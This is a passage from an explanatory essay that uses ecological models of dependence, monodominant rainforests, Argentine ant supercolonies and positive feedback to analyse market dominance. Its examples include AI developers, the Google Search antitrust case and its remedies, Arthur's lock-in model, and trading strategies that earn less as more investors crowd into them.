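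Dependence is often one-sided. *Microbial Systems Ecology to Understand Cross-Feeding in Microbiomes* describes a continuum from mutualism, where both partners benefit, to parasitism, where one benefits at the other's expense. A small AI company that builds products on a large developer's model depends on that developer, but the developer may be barely affected if the company fails. The company survives because the developer allows it to, and nothing ensures that it will recover if the terms change.

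Free-riders can also ruin the supply, as in the version of the model where helpers keep none of the benefit. Developers that copy leading AI models resemble these free-riders, and whether anyone continues to pay for the original work will depend partly on how much of the benefit the original developer keeps.

A shared supplier can help competitors coexist. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* describes two *E. coli* strains in a liquid with plenty of the amino acids they need. The slower strain declined from all five starting frequencies, so the faster one would displace it. According to the study, coexistence becomes possible when a bacterium that supplies both strains limits their growth. But losing that supplier would then harm both strains.

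Partners that cannot live apart can collapse together in the same way. *Bacterial Communities* gives the example of *Smithella* and *Marinobacter*, which must work together to break down alkanes, a component of oil, into acetate. The invasion test does not suit such a pair, because removing one partner leaves the other with no "usual abundance" to return to. The pair might persist for a very long time and still not recover from a single bad event. *Disruption of cross-feeding interactions by invading taxa can cause invasional meltdown* argues that an invader can also disrupt the feeding links in a community and make it easier for further invaders to enter.

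### From dependence to fusion

Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food in the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria. More than a billion years ago, some of these bacteria began to live inside another cell. They lost many of their genes, and many others moved into the host's nucleus. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes and import most of their proteins from the rest of the cell. Mitochondria can't survive outside the cell, and almost all complex cells need them or something derived from them.

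Biologists still disagree about how the partnership between mitochondria and their host cells began and in what order the changes happened, but the result is clearly fusion. Mitochondria pass from one generation to the next inside the host's cells, so a mitochondrion usually leaves descendants only if its host does. The host's nucleus holds most of the instructions for building both. Their DNA still distinguishes the two lineages, but they reproduce as one organism.

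L and S never came close to fusing, although they have shared a flask for tens of thousands of generations. Each cell reproduces on its own, each type can grow without the other, and their shares rise and fall separately. Partners are more likely to fuse if they can't replace each other and always reproduce together.

Companies can go through similar steps much faster. Suppose two AI developers each need a component that only the other makes. Either would lose its supply by ruining the other, so both survive for now. But each also risks a price rise or a refusal to supply, and it can remove that risk by signing an exclusive contract, buying a share of the other company or merging with it. The harder the other company is to replace, the more reason each has to keep it in business, but also to take control of it.

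## Rainforests dominated by one tree species

In the cases so far, something usually helped a rare competitor recover, but in some communities the common competitor has the advantage. A hectare of tropical forest can hold more than 250 tree species, yet in parts of central Africa a single species, *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, fills most of the canopy for kilometres. Ecologists call such forests monodominant. According to the German biodiversity research centre iDiv (2016), the usual threshold is 60 per cent of the trees, and at least 22 species form such forests.

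### One species beside a hundred

*Gilbertiodendron* is an evergreen legume that grows up to 45 metres tall. In *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae)*, Glick, Umunay and colleagues (2023) report that it dominates blocks of up to several thousand hectares, where it makes up 63 to 90 per cent of the canopy. The boundary with mixed forest is often sharp.

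*Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa* (Peh, Sonké and colleagues, 2014) compared three one-hectare plots of *Gilbertiodendron* forest in Cameroon with three plots of mixed forest 450 to 820 metres away. The soils did not differ significantly, so a change in soil does not seem to explain the boundary between the two forests. The mixed plots had about 114 tree species per hectare and no *Gilbertiodendron*. The monodominant plots had about 36 species, and *Gilbertiodendron* made up 85 per cent of the above-ground biomass. At that share, the effective number of species is below 1.4, however many other species make up the rest.

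Other species persisted in the monodominant plots, which gained five species and lost two between 2005 and 2013. The species that lived there tended to have dense wood, tolerate shade and be common in the mixed forest nearby, so seed from outside may be sustaining some of them. In the Ituri Forest of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, an earlier survey found 56 species per hectare under *Gilbertiodendron*, compared with 68 in mixed forest. Many competitors can therefore survive under monodominance, though they lose almost all of their share of the forest.

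Water does not explain the pattern well either. *Functional community structure of African monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* reports that the species has traits suited to riversides, where many of its stands grow. But *Mapping of Monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei Forest Across the Western Congo Basin* (2025) used satellite images to map three national parks where Cameroon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo meet, and found only 11.4 per cent of the *Gilbertiodendron* forest within 250 metres of a river. The map, which was correct at 83 per cent of check points, shows *Gilbertiodendron* on 29 per cent of the forested area. The figure is about 2 per cent in a region just to the south.

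### What the adult trees do to the forest floor

Torti, Coley and Kursar (2001), in *Causes and Consequences of Monodominance in Tropical Lowland Forests*, proposed that adult *Gilbertiodendron* trees create conditions that their own seedlings tolerate better than those of other species do. At Ituri, they found that only 0.57 per cent of full sunlight reached the ground in *Gilbertiodendron* forest, against 1.15 per cent in mixed forest. Leaf litter was almost three times as deep and took about seven months to turn over, compared with three. Available nitrogen was a third as high.

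A small seed that lands on deep litter may run out of reserves before its root reaches the soil. *Gilbertiodendron* seeds weigh about 18 grams when dry, the heaviest of any shade-tolerant species studied. Most land within a few metres of the parent's crown, where the litter is deep. *Gilbertiodendron* saplings also survived better over ten years than those of *Julbernardia seretii*, another tree that can dominate locally.

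Torti and colleagues tested one step in this argument by putting *Gilbertiodendron* leaves and mixed-forest leaves in mesh bags and leaving some of each in both forests. After ten weeks, both kinds had rotted two to three times faster in the mixed forest, and within either forest there was no significant difference between them. So the slow decay came from conditions in the *Gilbertiodendron* forest, whereas their own list of traits attributes it to poor-quality leaves. One possible reason for the slow decay is that the *Gilbertiodendron* litter held about a fifth as many insects, mites and other small animals as the mixed-forest litter. War stopped the experiment after the first collection, so it could have missed differences between the leaves that take longer to appear.

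Another candidate explanation for dominance is *ectomycorrhizal* fungi, which sheathe a tree's roots and trade nutrients for sugar. Most tropical trees have a different type of fungal partner. *Gilbertiodendron* has ectomycorrhizal fungi, but *Mora excelsa*, which dominates forests in Trinidad, does not. At Ituri, a *Manilkara* species has them but never dominates. Torti and colleagues concluded that these fungi are neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance.

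Dominant trees might also escape their enemies, for instance by dropping so much seed at once that animals cannot eat it all. At Ituri, however, animals ate much of the *Gilbertiodendron* seed in a year of heavy seeding, and its young leaves suffered more damage than those of any other species surveyed. Enemies like those that thinned out common seedlings in Belize may well be present at Ituri too, but too weak to offset the advantages of being common.

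No single trait accounts for every case, so *Mechanisms of monodominance in diverse tropical tree-dominated systems* (Peh, Lewis and Lloyd, 2011) combines the proposed explanations. In its framework, several traits occur together in a forest that storms and fires rarely disturb, and positive feedbacks make dominance more likely. Different species can become dominant in different ways. This reconciles conflicting results but makes the framework hard to refute, because a dominant tree that lacks one trait may have become dominant in another way.

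The evidence that dominant species share a common set of traits is also limited. Torti and colleagues compared nine dominant species on eleven traits and concluded that they share a similar suite. *Gilbertiodendron* has nine of the traits, but *Cynometra alexandri* has only one for certain, poor seed dispersal, which is the only trait all nine species share. The measurements at Ituri show convincingly that the forest floor differs, but the claim that this difference keeps other species out is mostly inferred. Testing that claim directly would require thinning the canopy or clearing the litter, then following the seedlings for decades.

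### A threshold and two stable states

If a species does better the commoner it is, its fate can depend on where it starts. Let $p$ be the share of *Gilbertiodendron* in a patch of forest, and suppose that its fitness and that of all other species together are

$$w_G = 0.6 + p, \qquad w_M = 1.$$

The share changes from one generation to the next by the same formula as in the model of the scale-eating fish. *Gilbertiodendron* and the other species are equally fit at $p = 0.4$ but, unlike the balance between the two forms of fish, this point is unstable. If *Gilbertiodendron* starts at 50 per cent, its fitness is 1.1 and it passes 90 per cent in ten generations. If it starts at 30 per cent, its fitness is 0.9 and it falls below 10 per cent in seven. The patch therefore has two *alternative stable states* on the same soil, one with almost nothing but *Gilbertiodendron* and one without it. A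 storm that cut its share from 95 to 35 per cent would move the patch to the second state, and it would stay there after the weather returned to normal.

A new arrival is always rare at first, so it fails the invasion test and must pass the threshold some other way. Poor dispersal may make this possible. Seedlings respond to the trees above them, and because *Gilbertiodendron* seeds fall close to the parent, the species has a large share of a few hundred square metres while it is still rare in the forest as a whole.

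Katembo, Libalah and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Stable Dominance States in the Congo Basin Forests*, looked for stable dominance states in 30 one-hectare plots near Kisangani. The plots fell into three groups with different leading species, and soil and slope did not explain the grouping. The leading species was also the same among large and small trees, which suggests that no species was replacing another. These results are consistent with stable states, but *Gilbertiodendron* never exceeded 39 per cent of the trees in a plot, and a single survey cannot show that a plot would return to its state after a disturbance. The researchers say that correlations can only offer clues without long-term experiments.

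Repeated surveys at Ituri suggest that the boundary moves. Glick and colleagues mapped every tree in three ten-hectare plots from 1994 to 2007 and found that *Gilbertiodendron* advanced into mixed forest by an average of 0.31 metres a year. Of 20 sections along the edges of five patches, eight advanced significantly, two retreated significantly and ten showed no clear change. The location of the edges depended partly on judgement, because the researchers chose the density of *Gilbertiodendron* that counted as a patch.

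Two forest states can both be stable even if the boundary between them moves. Each can resist a few scattered invaders, but where the two meet, one usually displaces the other. In that case, the mixed forest is safe only until a single-species patch reaches it, and at this speed a patch takes about 320 years to advance 100 metres.

Charcoal from Ituri about 2,000 years old contains *Julbernardia* and *Cynometra* but no *Gilbertiodendron*. A round stand spreading from a single tree at 0.31 metres a year would take about 18,000 years to cover 100 square kilometres, and some stands are larger than that. So *Gilbertiodendron* must have spread from many points or once spread faster, unless it was there all along and left no charcoal in the samples.

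### Experiments on soil organisms

Feedback between plants and soil organisms is easier to test than feedback through shade, because a seedling and its soil fit in a pot. Researchers grow seedlings of species A and B both in soil where A has lived and in soil where B has lived. They then calculate

$$I = (A_a - A_b) + (B_b - B_a),$$

where $A_b$, for example, is the growth of species A in B's soil. If $I$ is negative, the two do better on average in each other's soil, and the soil helps whichever is rare. If it is positive, each improves the ground for its own kind, which is the condition for a threshold. Suppose A grows 10 grams in its own soil and 8 in B's, while B grows 9 in its own and 8 in A's. Then $I$ is 3, and A and B would tend to exclude each other.

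In 2017, the ecologist Jonathan Bennett and his colleagues published such tests on 55 North American tree species. Species with ectomycorrhizal fungi tended to do better near their own kind, while those with the type of fungus more common in the tropics tended to do worse. A decade earlier, Krista McGuire had studied *Dicymbe corymbosa*, which dominates patches of forest in Guyana. Seedlings that could connect to the adult trees' fungal network grew more and survived more often than seedlings cut off from it.

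Soil fungi can also limit and help a dominant species at the same time. *Interactions with soil fungi alter density dependence and neighborhood effects* describes a four-year field experiment in Borneo with *Dryobalanops aromatica*, a dominant tree with ectomycorrhizal partners. Fungi made more seedlings die as crowding increased, but they also tended to make the seedlings grow faster. Seedlings survived better among seedlings of their own species than among those of other species, the reverse of what most observational studies of tropical forests have found.

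Fukami (2017) links these fungi to alternative stable states. If trees with the same kind of fungal partner become common in a place early on, perhaps by chance, they build up the fungi that their seedlings need. A whole group of species could benefit, so this feedback may explain why one type of tree dominates but not why a single species does. Fungal partners have the best experimental support of the proposed causes, but the experiments were done on other trees, and *Mora* dominates without these fungi.

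### The Argentine ant

Takeovers can be much faster than this. The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is native to the Paraná River region of South America, and trade has carried it to every continent except Antarctica. Its queens walk to new nests with workers, and a population can advance more than 100 metres in a year.

In South America, workers from neighbouring colonies often fight. Where the ants have been introduced, they mostly don't, and workers and queens move freely between nests that may be far apart. Ants recognise members of their own colony by the chemicals on their bodies, and biologists call a population that treats all its nests as one a *supercolony*. One supercolony runs along most of the Californian coast. In 2002, Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller described another that stretched for 6,000 kilometres from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Its workers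 never attacked each other, but they always attacked workers from a second, smaller supercolony in Spain.

In 1998, David Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case tested how the loss of aggression between colonies affects Argentine ants. They compared laboratory pairs of colonies that fought with pairs that did not. In the peaceful pairs, fewer workers died and more foraged, and the colonies collected more food and grew larger.

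In the equations for two competitors, such a change lowers the harm a species does to itself. Suppose the invader and a native ant each limit themselves with strength 1 and each other with strength 0.6. Both persist, at an abundance of 0.625 each. Now let the invader's colonies stop fighting, so that its self-limitation falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The invader alone now reaches an abundance of 2 instead of 1, and a rare native facing it declines at a fifth of its maximum growth rate. The invader wins because it has become more numerous, even though it has gained no advantage in any single encounter with the native. If its self-limitation had fallen only to 0.7, both species would have persisted.

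In Californian woodland, most native ants that forage above ground disappear as the Argentine ant advances. Holway compared the invader with native species at baits in northern California. The natives faced a trade-off, since those that found food quickly were poor at holding it. The Argentine ant was good at both, largely because of its greater numbers. One native, the winter ant *Prenolepis imparis*, often survives through niche partitioning by time, foraging in cold weather when the invader is less active.

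Biologists disagree about why the fighting stopped. In 2000, Neil Tsutsui and colleagues found less genetic variety in introduced ants than in native ones, and suggested that the small number of founders had passed on too few recognition signals for their descendants to tell each other apart. Giraud and colleagues found only a small loss of variety in Europe and proposed instead that rare signals die out because colonies with rare signals have many enemies, while colonies with common ones have few. This is positive frequency dependence again, within a single species. Pedersen's group later found supercolonies in South America too, though much smaller ones. Perhaps the founders never lost their aggression and just had no neighbours to fight.

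The ant's success may also have other causes. It left behind strong competitors such as fire ants, and it feeds on the sugary waste of sap-sucking insects, which are plentiful in farms and gardens. In dry southern California it needs moist soil and thrives near irrigation. The laboratory experiment shows that peace makes Argentine ant colonies larger, but it doesn't show how much of the takeover is due to peace rather than to water or the absence of strong competitors.

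Some of these takeovers have ended without human help. In 2012, Meghan Cooling, Philip Lester and colleagues reported that the ant had collapsed at 40 per cent of the sites they surveyed in New Zealand, after an average of about 14 years. Other ants had at least partly returned. The cause is unknown. It may be disease, which could spread easily between nests that exchange workers, but a poor climate may also have contributed.

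### Takeovers that last and takeovers that do not

Ecologists separate two kinds of monodominant forest. In one, a fast-growing species fills a clearing but its seedlings cannot survive in the shade of the adults, so its dominance lasts a single generation. In the other, the dominant species replaces itself, as *Gilbertiodendron* does. Glick and colleagues know of little evidence that any tree can succeed *Gilbertiodendron* without a major disturbance, but the old charcoal led Torti and colleagues to suggest that such forests may arise and disappear regularly. A species' high share at one moment is therefore a poor guide to how long its dominance will last. It is more useful to ask whether its seedlings can establish themselves under the conditions the adults create.

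*First evidence of a monodominant (Englerodendron, Amherstieae, Detarioideae, Leguminosae) tropical moist forest* describes an example from Ethiopia that is almost 22 million years old. The twenty-two dominant species are only a tiny fraction of the world's tropical tree species, and Torti and colleagues found the Amazon relatively free of such forests. Likewise, only a handful of the ant species that people have spread around the world form vast supercolonies. But a single dominant tree species can cover a large area, as in the national parks where one holds 29 per cent of the forest.

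Among AI developers, the equivalent of the tree is a leader whose product improves as it grows, as may happen with search engines that learn from their users. The equivalent of the ant is a system whose copies stop interfering with each other, for example because copies of one model cooperate. The copies would still need computing power and customers, as a supercolony still needs food, so self-limitation would weaken but not disappear. Rivals' survival would depend on how much it weakened, and they could be displaced even if no single copy were better than their own systems.

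## Web search and the returns to being large

Google Search dominates its market about as thoroughly as *Gilbertiodendron* dominates its forests. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) uses data from the web-traffic firm Statcounter to put Google's share of worldwide search at 91.05 per cent in October 2026. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages Statcounter's data by year and finds that Google's share stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 per cent throughout. Google's share is somewhat lower in the United States, where Search Engine Journal's *The Top 6 Search Engines Market Share* puts it at 84.13 per cent and Microsoft's Bing at 10.52. From these shares, the effective number of competitors is about 1.4 in the United States and, on the March 2026 figures, 1.2 worldwide.

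Statcounter counts the visits that search engines send to websites. It therefore misses searches that end without a click, which Searchlab puts at 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026. It also gives Baidu, China's leading search engine, only 0.55 per cent of the world market, so it probably covers little Chinese search traffic. It leaves out questions people ask chatbots.

### How users bring more users

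In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that run beside the results. He described a loop in which Google records which results people click and which they abandon, and uses this record to rank pages better, especially for unusual queries. Better results attract users, and users attract advertisers. Google shares its advertising revenue with Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers, who make Google the default search engine, and the defaults bring in more searches.

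Google paid about 26 billion dollars for defaults in 2021, and about half of all American searches went through them. According to the ruling, Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. Because Bing gets fewer searches, it has less data, less revenue and less money to offer Apple, which in turn limits its searches.

Defaults affect what people use. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80 per cent of searches. That share overstates the effect of the default, since people who dislike Bing may already have moved to another browser.

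### Google's case that it won on quality

Google's lawyer John Schmidtlein told the court that "Google is winning because it's better", the NZ Herald reported. In its appeal, Google says it "just prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", as quoted in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). It argues that its payments did not stop rivals from making better offers, and that the judge never found that its customers would have chosen a rival without the payments. Apple was free to promote other search engines and lists several in Safari's settings.

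There is good evidence that Google's search engine is better than Bing. Mehta found that Google had the best search engine, and the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that no price Microsoft could offer would make Apple switch to Bing. But some of Google's lead could come from its size. Because the feedback loop improves the larger search engine, comparing the two products today can't show how good Bing would be with Google's users.

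In a field experiment published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues separated some of these causes. When they made American desktop users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of switching did not seem to hold many people back. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. They also estimated that giving Microsoft Google's data on queries and clicks would have a limited effect on market shares. This suggests that habit and unfamiliarity protect Google more than the judge's loop implies, and that data protects it less. However, the estimate about data was for an established rival, and a new search engine with almost no data might gain more.

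### Arthur's model of lock-in

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as a telephone does. Economists use *increasing returns* for the broader case in which each adoption makes the next more attractive for any reason, including better data or lower costs. Search mostly has increasing returns of this broader kind, since few people care which search engine their friends use.

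In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies, A and B, that compete under increasing returns. Users arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Suppose half of them value A 3 units more than B, the other half value B 3 units more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. Once either technology is 30 users ahead, its lead is worth 3 units, which cancels the other group's preference. If people break ties by joining the leader, everyone joins it from then on.

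The model always ends with one technology winning, after 900 arrivals on average. Neither technology is better overall, so chance decides the winner, especially early on. If A is ever 10 users ahead, it wins two times in three. If popularity adds nothing to a technology's value, both keep about half the market. If each user lowers that value by 0.1, perhaps because of crowding, a lead of 30 drives the next users to the other technology, and the shares stay close to equal.

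Arthur also showed how a market can settle on the worse product. Suppose all users are alike, and product A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each existing user, while product B is worth 4 units plus 0.3 for each. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after. By the hundredth user, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many users. Nobody wants to switch alone, because a lone user of B gets only 4.

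Economists disagree about how often this happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little reliable evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example, was worse than its rival. Arthur's basic model also leaves out the possibility that a company owning B could pay early users to join. Search differs from the model too, because people can choose again with every query.

### One formula for shares that diverge or converge

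A single formula can describe both kinds of feedback. If one of two competitors has share $s$, let its next share be

$$s' = \frac{s^\gamma}{s^\gamma + (1-s)^\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ measures how strongly size helps. If $\gamma = 2$, a share of 55 per cent becomes $0.3025/(0.3025+0.2025)$, or 60 per cent, then 69, 83 and 96. If $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes 52.5 per cent, then 51.3 and 50.6, and approaches 50. If $\gamma = 1$, it doesn't change. A competitor with 1 per cent of the market falls to 0.01 per cent when $\gamma = 2$ and rises to 9 per cent when $\gamma = 0.5$, so a small competitor with an equally good product passes the invasion test only if $\gamma$ is below 1.

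To include quality, multiply by $q$, the number of times more attractive the first product is than the second at equal size:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = q\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose a new search engine is three times as attractive as the leader but has only 10 per cent of the market. If $\gamma = 2$, its share falls to 3.6 per cent. It would have needed to start with more than 25 per cent to grow, which is the same kind of threshold as in the rainforest. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the newcomer grows until it has 90 per cent, and the older engine keeps the remaining 10.

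A constant $\gamma$ of 2 fits Google's history badly. At that value, a share of 90 per cent would have become 98.8 per cent in one step, yet Google's share has hardly moved since 2010. One possibility is that $\gamma$ is below 1 and Google is far more attractive than its rivals, as with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $q = 3$, which would suit Google's defence. Another is that size helps a great deal in the middle of the range of market shares, but small rivals have refuges, such as Bing's default position on Windows computers or Yandex's home market in Russia. Steady shares are consistent with both. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether a rival that suddenly gained a third of the market kept growing or fell back.

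### What raises and lowers the exponent

Data raises $\gamma$, but by less as it accumulates, because the millionth click on a common query improves a search engine's results very little. Scale also raises $\gamma$, because a search engine has to collect and store the web whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. A default placement helps any firm that holds it, so it raises $\gamma$ only because the largest firm can pay the most for it. This is why Google's payments matter more than defaults as such. Switching costs keep customers where they are, which on its own brings $\gamma$ closer to 1. They therefore preserve an existing lead and weaken any tendency for shares to return to parity. AI that speeds up AI research might add another feedback loop that raises $\gamma$.

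Differing tastes lower $\gamma$. DuckDuckGo keeps a small following among people who care about privacy and aren't swayed by Google's popularity. Using several suppliers also lowers it, because a customer who already uses two products can shift work to the smaller one without giving up the larger. Congestion lowers it most directly. More searches hardly slow Google down, but advertisers compete with each other for positions, and Search Engine Journal notes that fewer brands do so on Bing. AI developers face worse congestion when they run short of chips and have to ration their services or raise prices.

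### The remedies and the appeals

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment in December. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Google may not make exclusive distribution deals and that its default contracts must end after one year. Google must also give qualified competitors information about its search index and certain user data, and supply them with search results and text advertisements. A Technical Committee helps the government enforce the six-year judgment, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

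Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for defaults altogether. He expected a payment ban to harm the companies that receive the money, including Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes with Chrome and which gets most of its revenue from Google. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the remedies therefore leave the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

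Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that Mehta held back from a breakup partly because he thought AI chatbots might change the market without one. Chatbots also led the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to widen its order. It treated those that answer general questions as a new threat to search engines, and ruled that Google may not make the same kind of exclusive deals for its own AI products. For example, Google can't make a phone maker take its Gemini chatbot in order to get Google Maps.

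Chatbot developers can qualify for the shared data too, and the judge named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble qualifying. A qualified competitor has to meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must prove this again every year, because the judge worried that some firms would take the data and abandon their plans to compete. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that the decision still does too little to stop Google from carrying its dominance into AI.

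The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had shared no data, because the committee had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who qualifies. Google has appealed against the whole ruling, and argues that AI companies should be excluded from the data in any case because their products did not exist in the period the lawsuit covered. The government has cross-appealed, and in July it asked the appeals court to consider banning Google from paying to be the default (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

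Google filed its last brief in the appeal in October 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the lower court about how far the remedies go. If Google wins the appeal, the data-sharing order falls, and if it loses, it can go to the Supreme Court (Mediafax, *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*).

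### Antitrust as an enemy of the common type

Antitrust law resembles a specialised enemy in that the American rule against monopolisation applies only to firms that have monopoly power or come close to it. A small search engine could sign the contracts that led to the verdict against Google without breaking that rule. But unlike a virus, which infects a common bacterium however it became common, the law does not attack size itself. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes an October brief in which Google wrote that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." A firm that reached a 90 per cent share through better products and increasing returns alone could keep it.

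The remedies act on some of the right quantities. Shorter contracts let rivals bid each year, and data sharing gives a small competitor part of what it would have learned from a larger market share, which should lower $\gamma$. How far it falls depends on whether data or habit protects Google, and Allcott's results suggest that habit matters more.

Delay is a serious weakness of antitrust enforcement. The government sued in October 2020, after Google had held about nine-tenths of the market for a decade, and the appeals court will rule more than six years after the suit. Chatbots arrived during the case, so the judge had to write remedies for a changed market. In the model of the scale-eating fish, enemies respond late but in every generation, whereas a court may respond to a dominant firm once in twenty years.

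The response also depends on politics. Officials choose which cases to bring, elections replace them, and a government that wants a national champion in AI may prefer to leave the leading company alone. Judges are also cautious. Rinehart (2025), in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, quotes Mehta's view that courts need "a healthy dose of humility" because judges are not industry experts.

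Finally, viruses multiply when their host becomes common, but antitrust enforcement doesn't automatically grow when Google gains users. American states joined this case and other countries bring their own, which provides some backup, but a single appeals court could still undo six years of work. Unlike natural enemies, antitrust authorities can block mergers. The Justice Department initially wanted Google to sell its stakes in rival AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press, but the final remedies do not require this.

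### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

Dominance of this kind can end. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95 per cent of the market for web browsers, partly because it was the default on Windows. Mozilla's Firefox took some of its users, and Google's Chrome, released in 2008, overtook it worldwide in 2012, according to Statcounter. Chrome was fast and free, and Google advertised it on its search page. Most websites worked in any browser, so switching was easy. People also began to use the web on smartphones, where Microsoft didn't have the advantage of being the default.

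An antitrust settlement limited Microsoft's power to punish computer makers that promoted rival browsers, though historians and economists disagree about how much this helped Google. The browser market did not stay open for long, because Chrome then became dominant.

Chatbots could end Google's dominance of search, as smartphones and Chrome ended Internet Explorer's dominance of browsing. OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2026, but Google's share of conventional search has not fallen below its usual range. ChatGPT relies on Bing's index to find web pages, according to Search Engine Journal, so its growth may help one of Google's older rivals. If chatbots replace search, several companies will share the new market only if size is less of an advantage there than in search. Otherwise a chatbot developer may take Google's position, or Google may keep it with its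 own chatbot.

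## Trading strategies that earn less as more investors use them

A search engine may improve as more people use it, but a trading strategy usually earns less as investors put more money into it, because trades move prices. Suppose a share will be worth 100 dollars in a year and costs 90 today, and each million dollars of buying raises its price by a dollar. An investor who puts in a million pays about 91 and earns 9.9 per cent. If several investors put in five million between them, they pay about 95 and earn 5.3 per cent. If they put in nine million, they pay about 99 and earn 1 per cent.

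The gap between price and value works like a nutrient that the strategy uses up, so Tilman's rule for one resource applies. An investor whose trading costs are 1 per cent can keep buying until the gap shrinks to about 1 per cent, and a rival whose costs are 3 per cent then loses money on every trade. Crowding reduces both investors' returns equally, so it doesn't protect the one with higher costs. Two strategies are more likely to last together if they exploit different gaps, because each then mostly shrinks its own gap.

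Some strategies earn more at first as more investors use them. According to *Market force, ecology and evolution*, an early work on markets as ecosystems by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer, trend followers also cause short-term trends. Those who join early can therefore profit when others buy later.

### What publication did to 97 strategies

Finance journals publish many patterns that would have predicted stock returns in the past. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 of them from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks it favoured and betting against the fifth it disfavoured. This return averaged 0.58 per cent a month over the years the original studies covered. It was 26 per cent lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

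McLean and Pontiff compared the three periods to separate the possible explanations. A pattern that researchers found by luck should vanish as soon as their data end. If the return rewards investors for bearing a risk, it should survive publication, because the risk is still there. If it comes from mispricing, it should shrink after publication as readers start to trade on it. McLean and Pontiff took 26 per cent as the most that luck could explain, since some traders probably knew of the pattern before publication, and the remaining 32 percentage points as the least that copying could explain.

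Trading patterns suggest that investors were using the published strategies. After publication, trading in the stocks involved increased, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, concentrated more on the stocks a strategy bets against. Strategies kept more of their return if they relied on stocks that are expensive or risky to trade. The decline in returns after publication was still 53 per cent when the researchers allowed for how all the strategies did in each month, so it was not just part of a general decline.

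Even so, copying may explain less than the 32 points. Trading rules that researchers found by searching mechanically through data also lost about half their return afterwards, although traders had no journal article to copy. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2017) examined 231 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Copying may need a market where investors with plenty of money can trade on new findings cheaply. Even the American strategies still earned about a quarter of a per cent a month before trading costs.

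### A market with three species

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three trading strategies. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below their estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random, with a weak pull towards the stock's value. The wealth invested in a strategy corresponds to a species' population, and it grows or shrinks with the strategy's returns.

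The researchers first held each strategy's share of wealth fixed and compared returns. Each strategy was the most profitable of the three for some range of wealth shares in which it held little of the wealth. When they let the shares change, wealth moved on average, from most starting points, towards a balance with about 43 per cent in noise trading, 34 in value investing and 23 in trend following. To see how the strategies affect each other at that balance, they estimated what ecologists call a *community matrix*. Each entry shows how strongly the return of the strategy on the left responds to more wealth in the strategy at the top.

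| Return to | More noise trading | More value investing | More trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | 0.89% | 0.82% |
| Value investors | 26.6% | −10.6% | 22.4% |
| Trend followers | 11.1% | 15.2% | −19.3% |

The diagonal entries are negative, so each strategy's return falls as it grows. If trend followers' share rises by one percentage point, their return falls by about 0.19 percentage points and that of value investors rises by about 0.22. A strategy that grows beyond its balance pushes prices out of line in ways the other two can exploit. Near the balance, each strategy therefore limits itself and helps its rivals, a stronger condition than stable coexistence requires.

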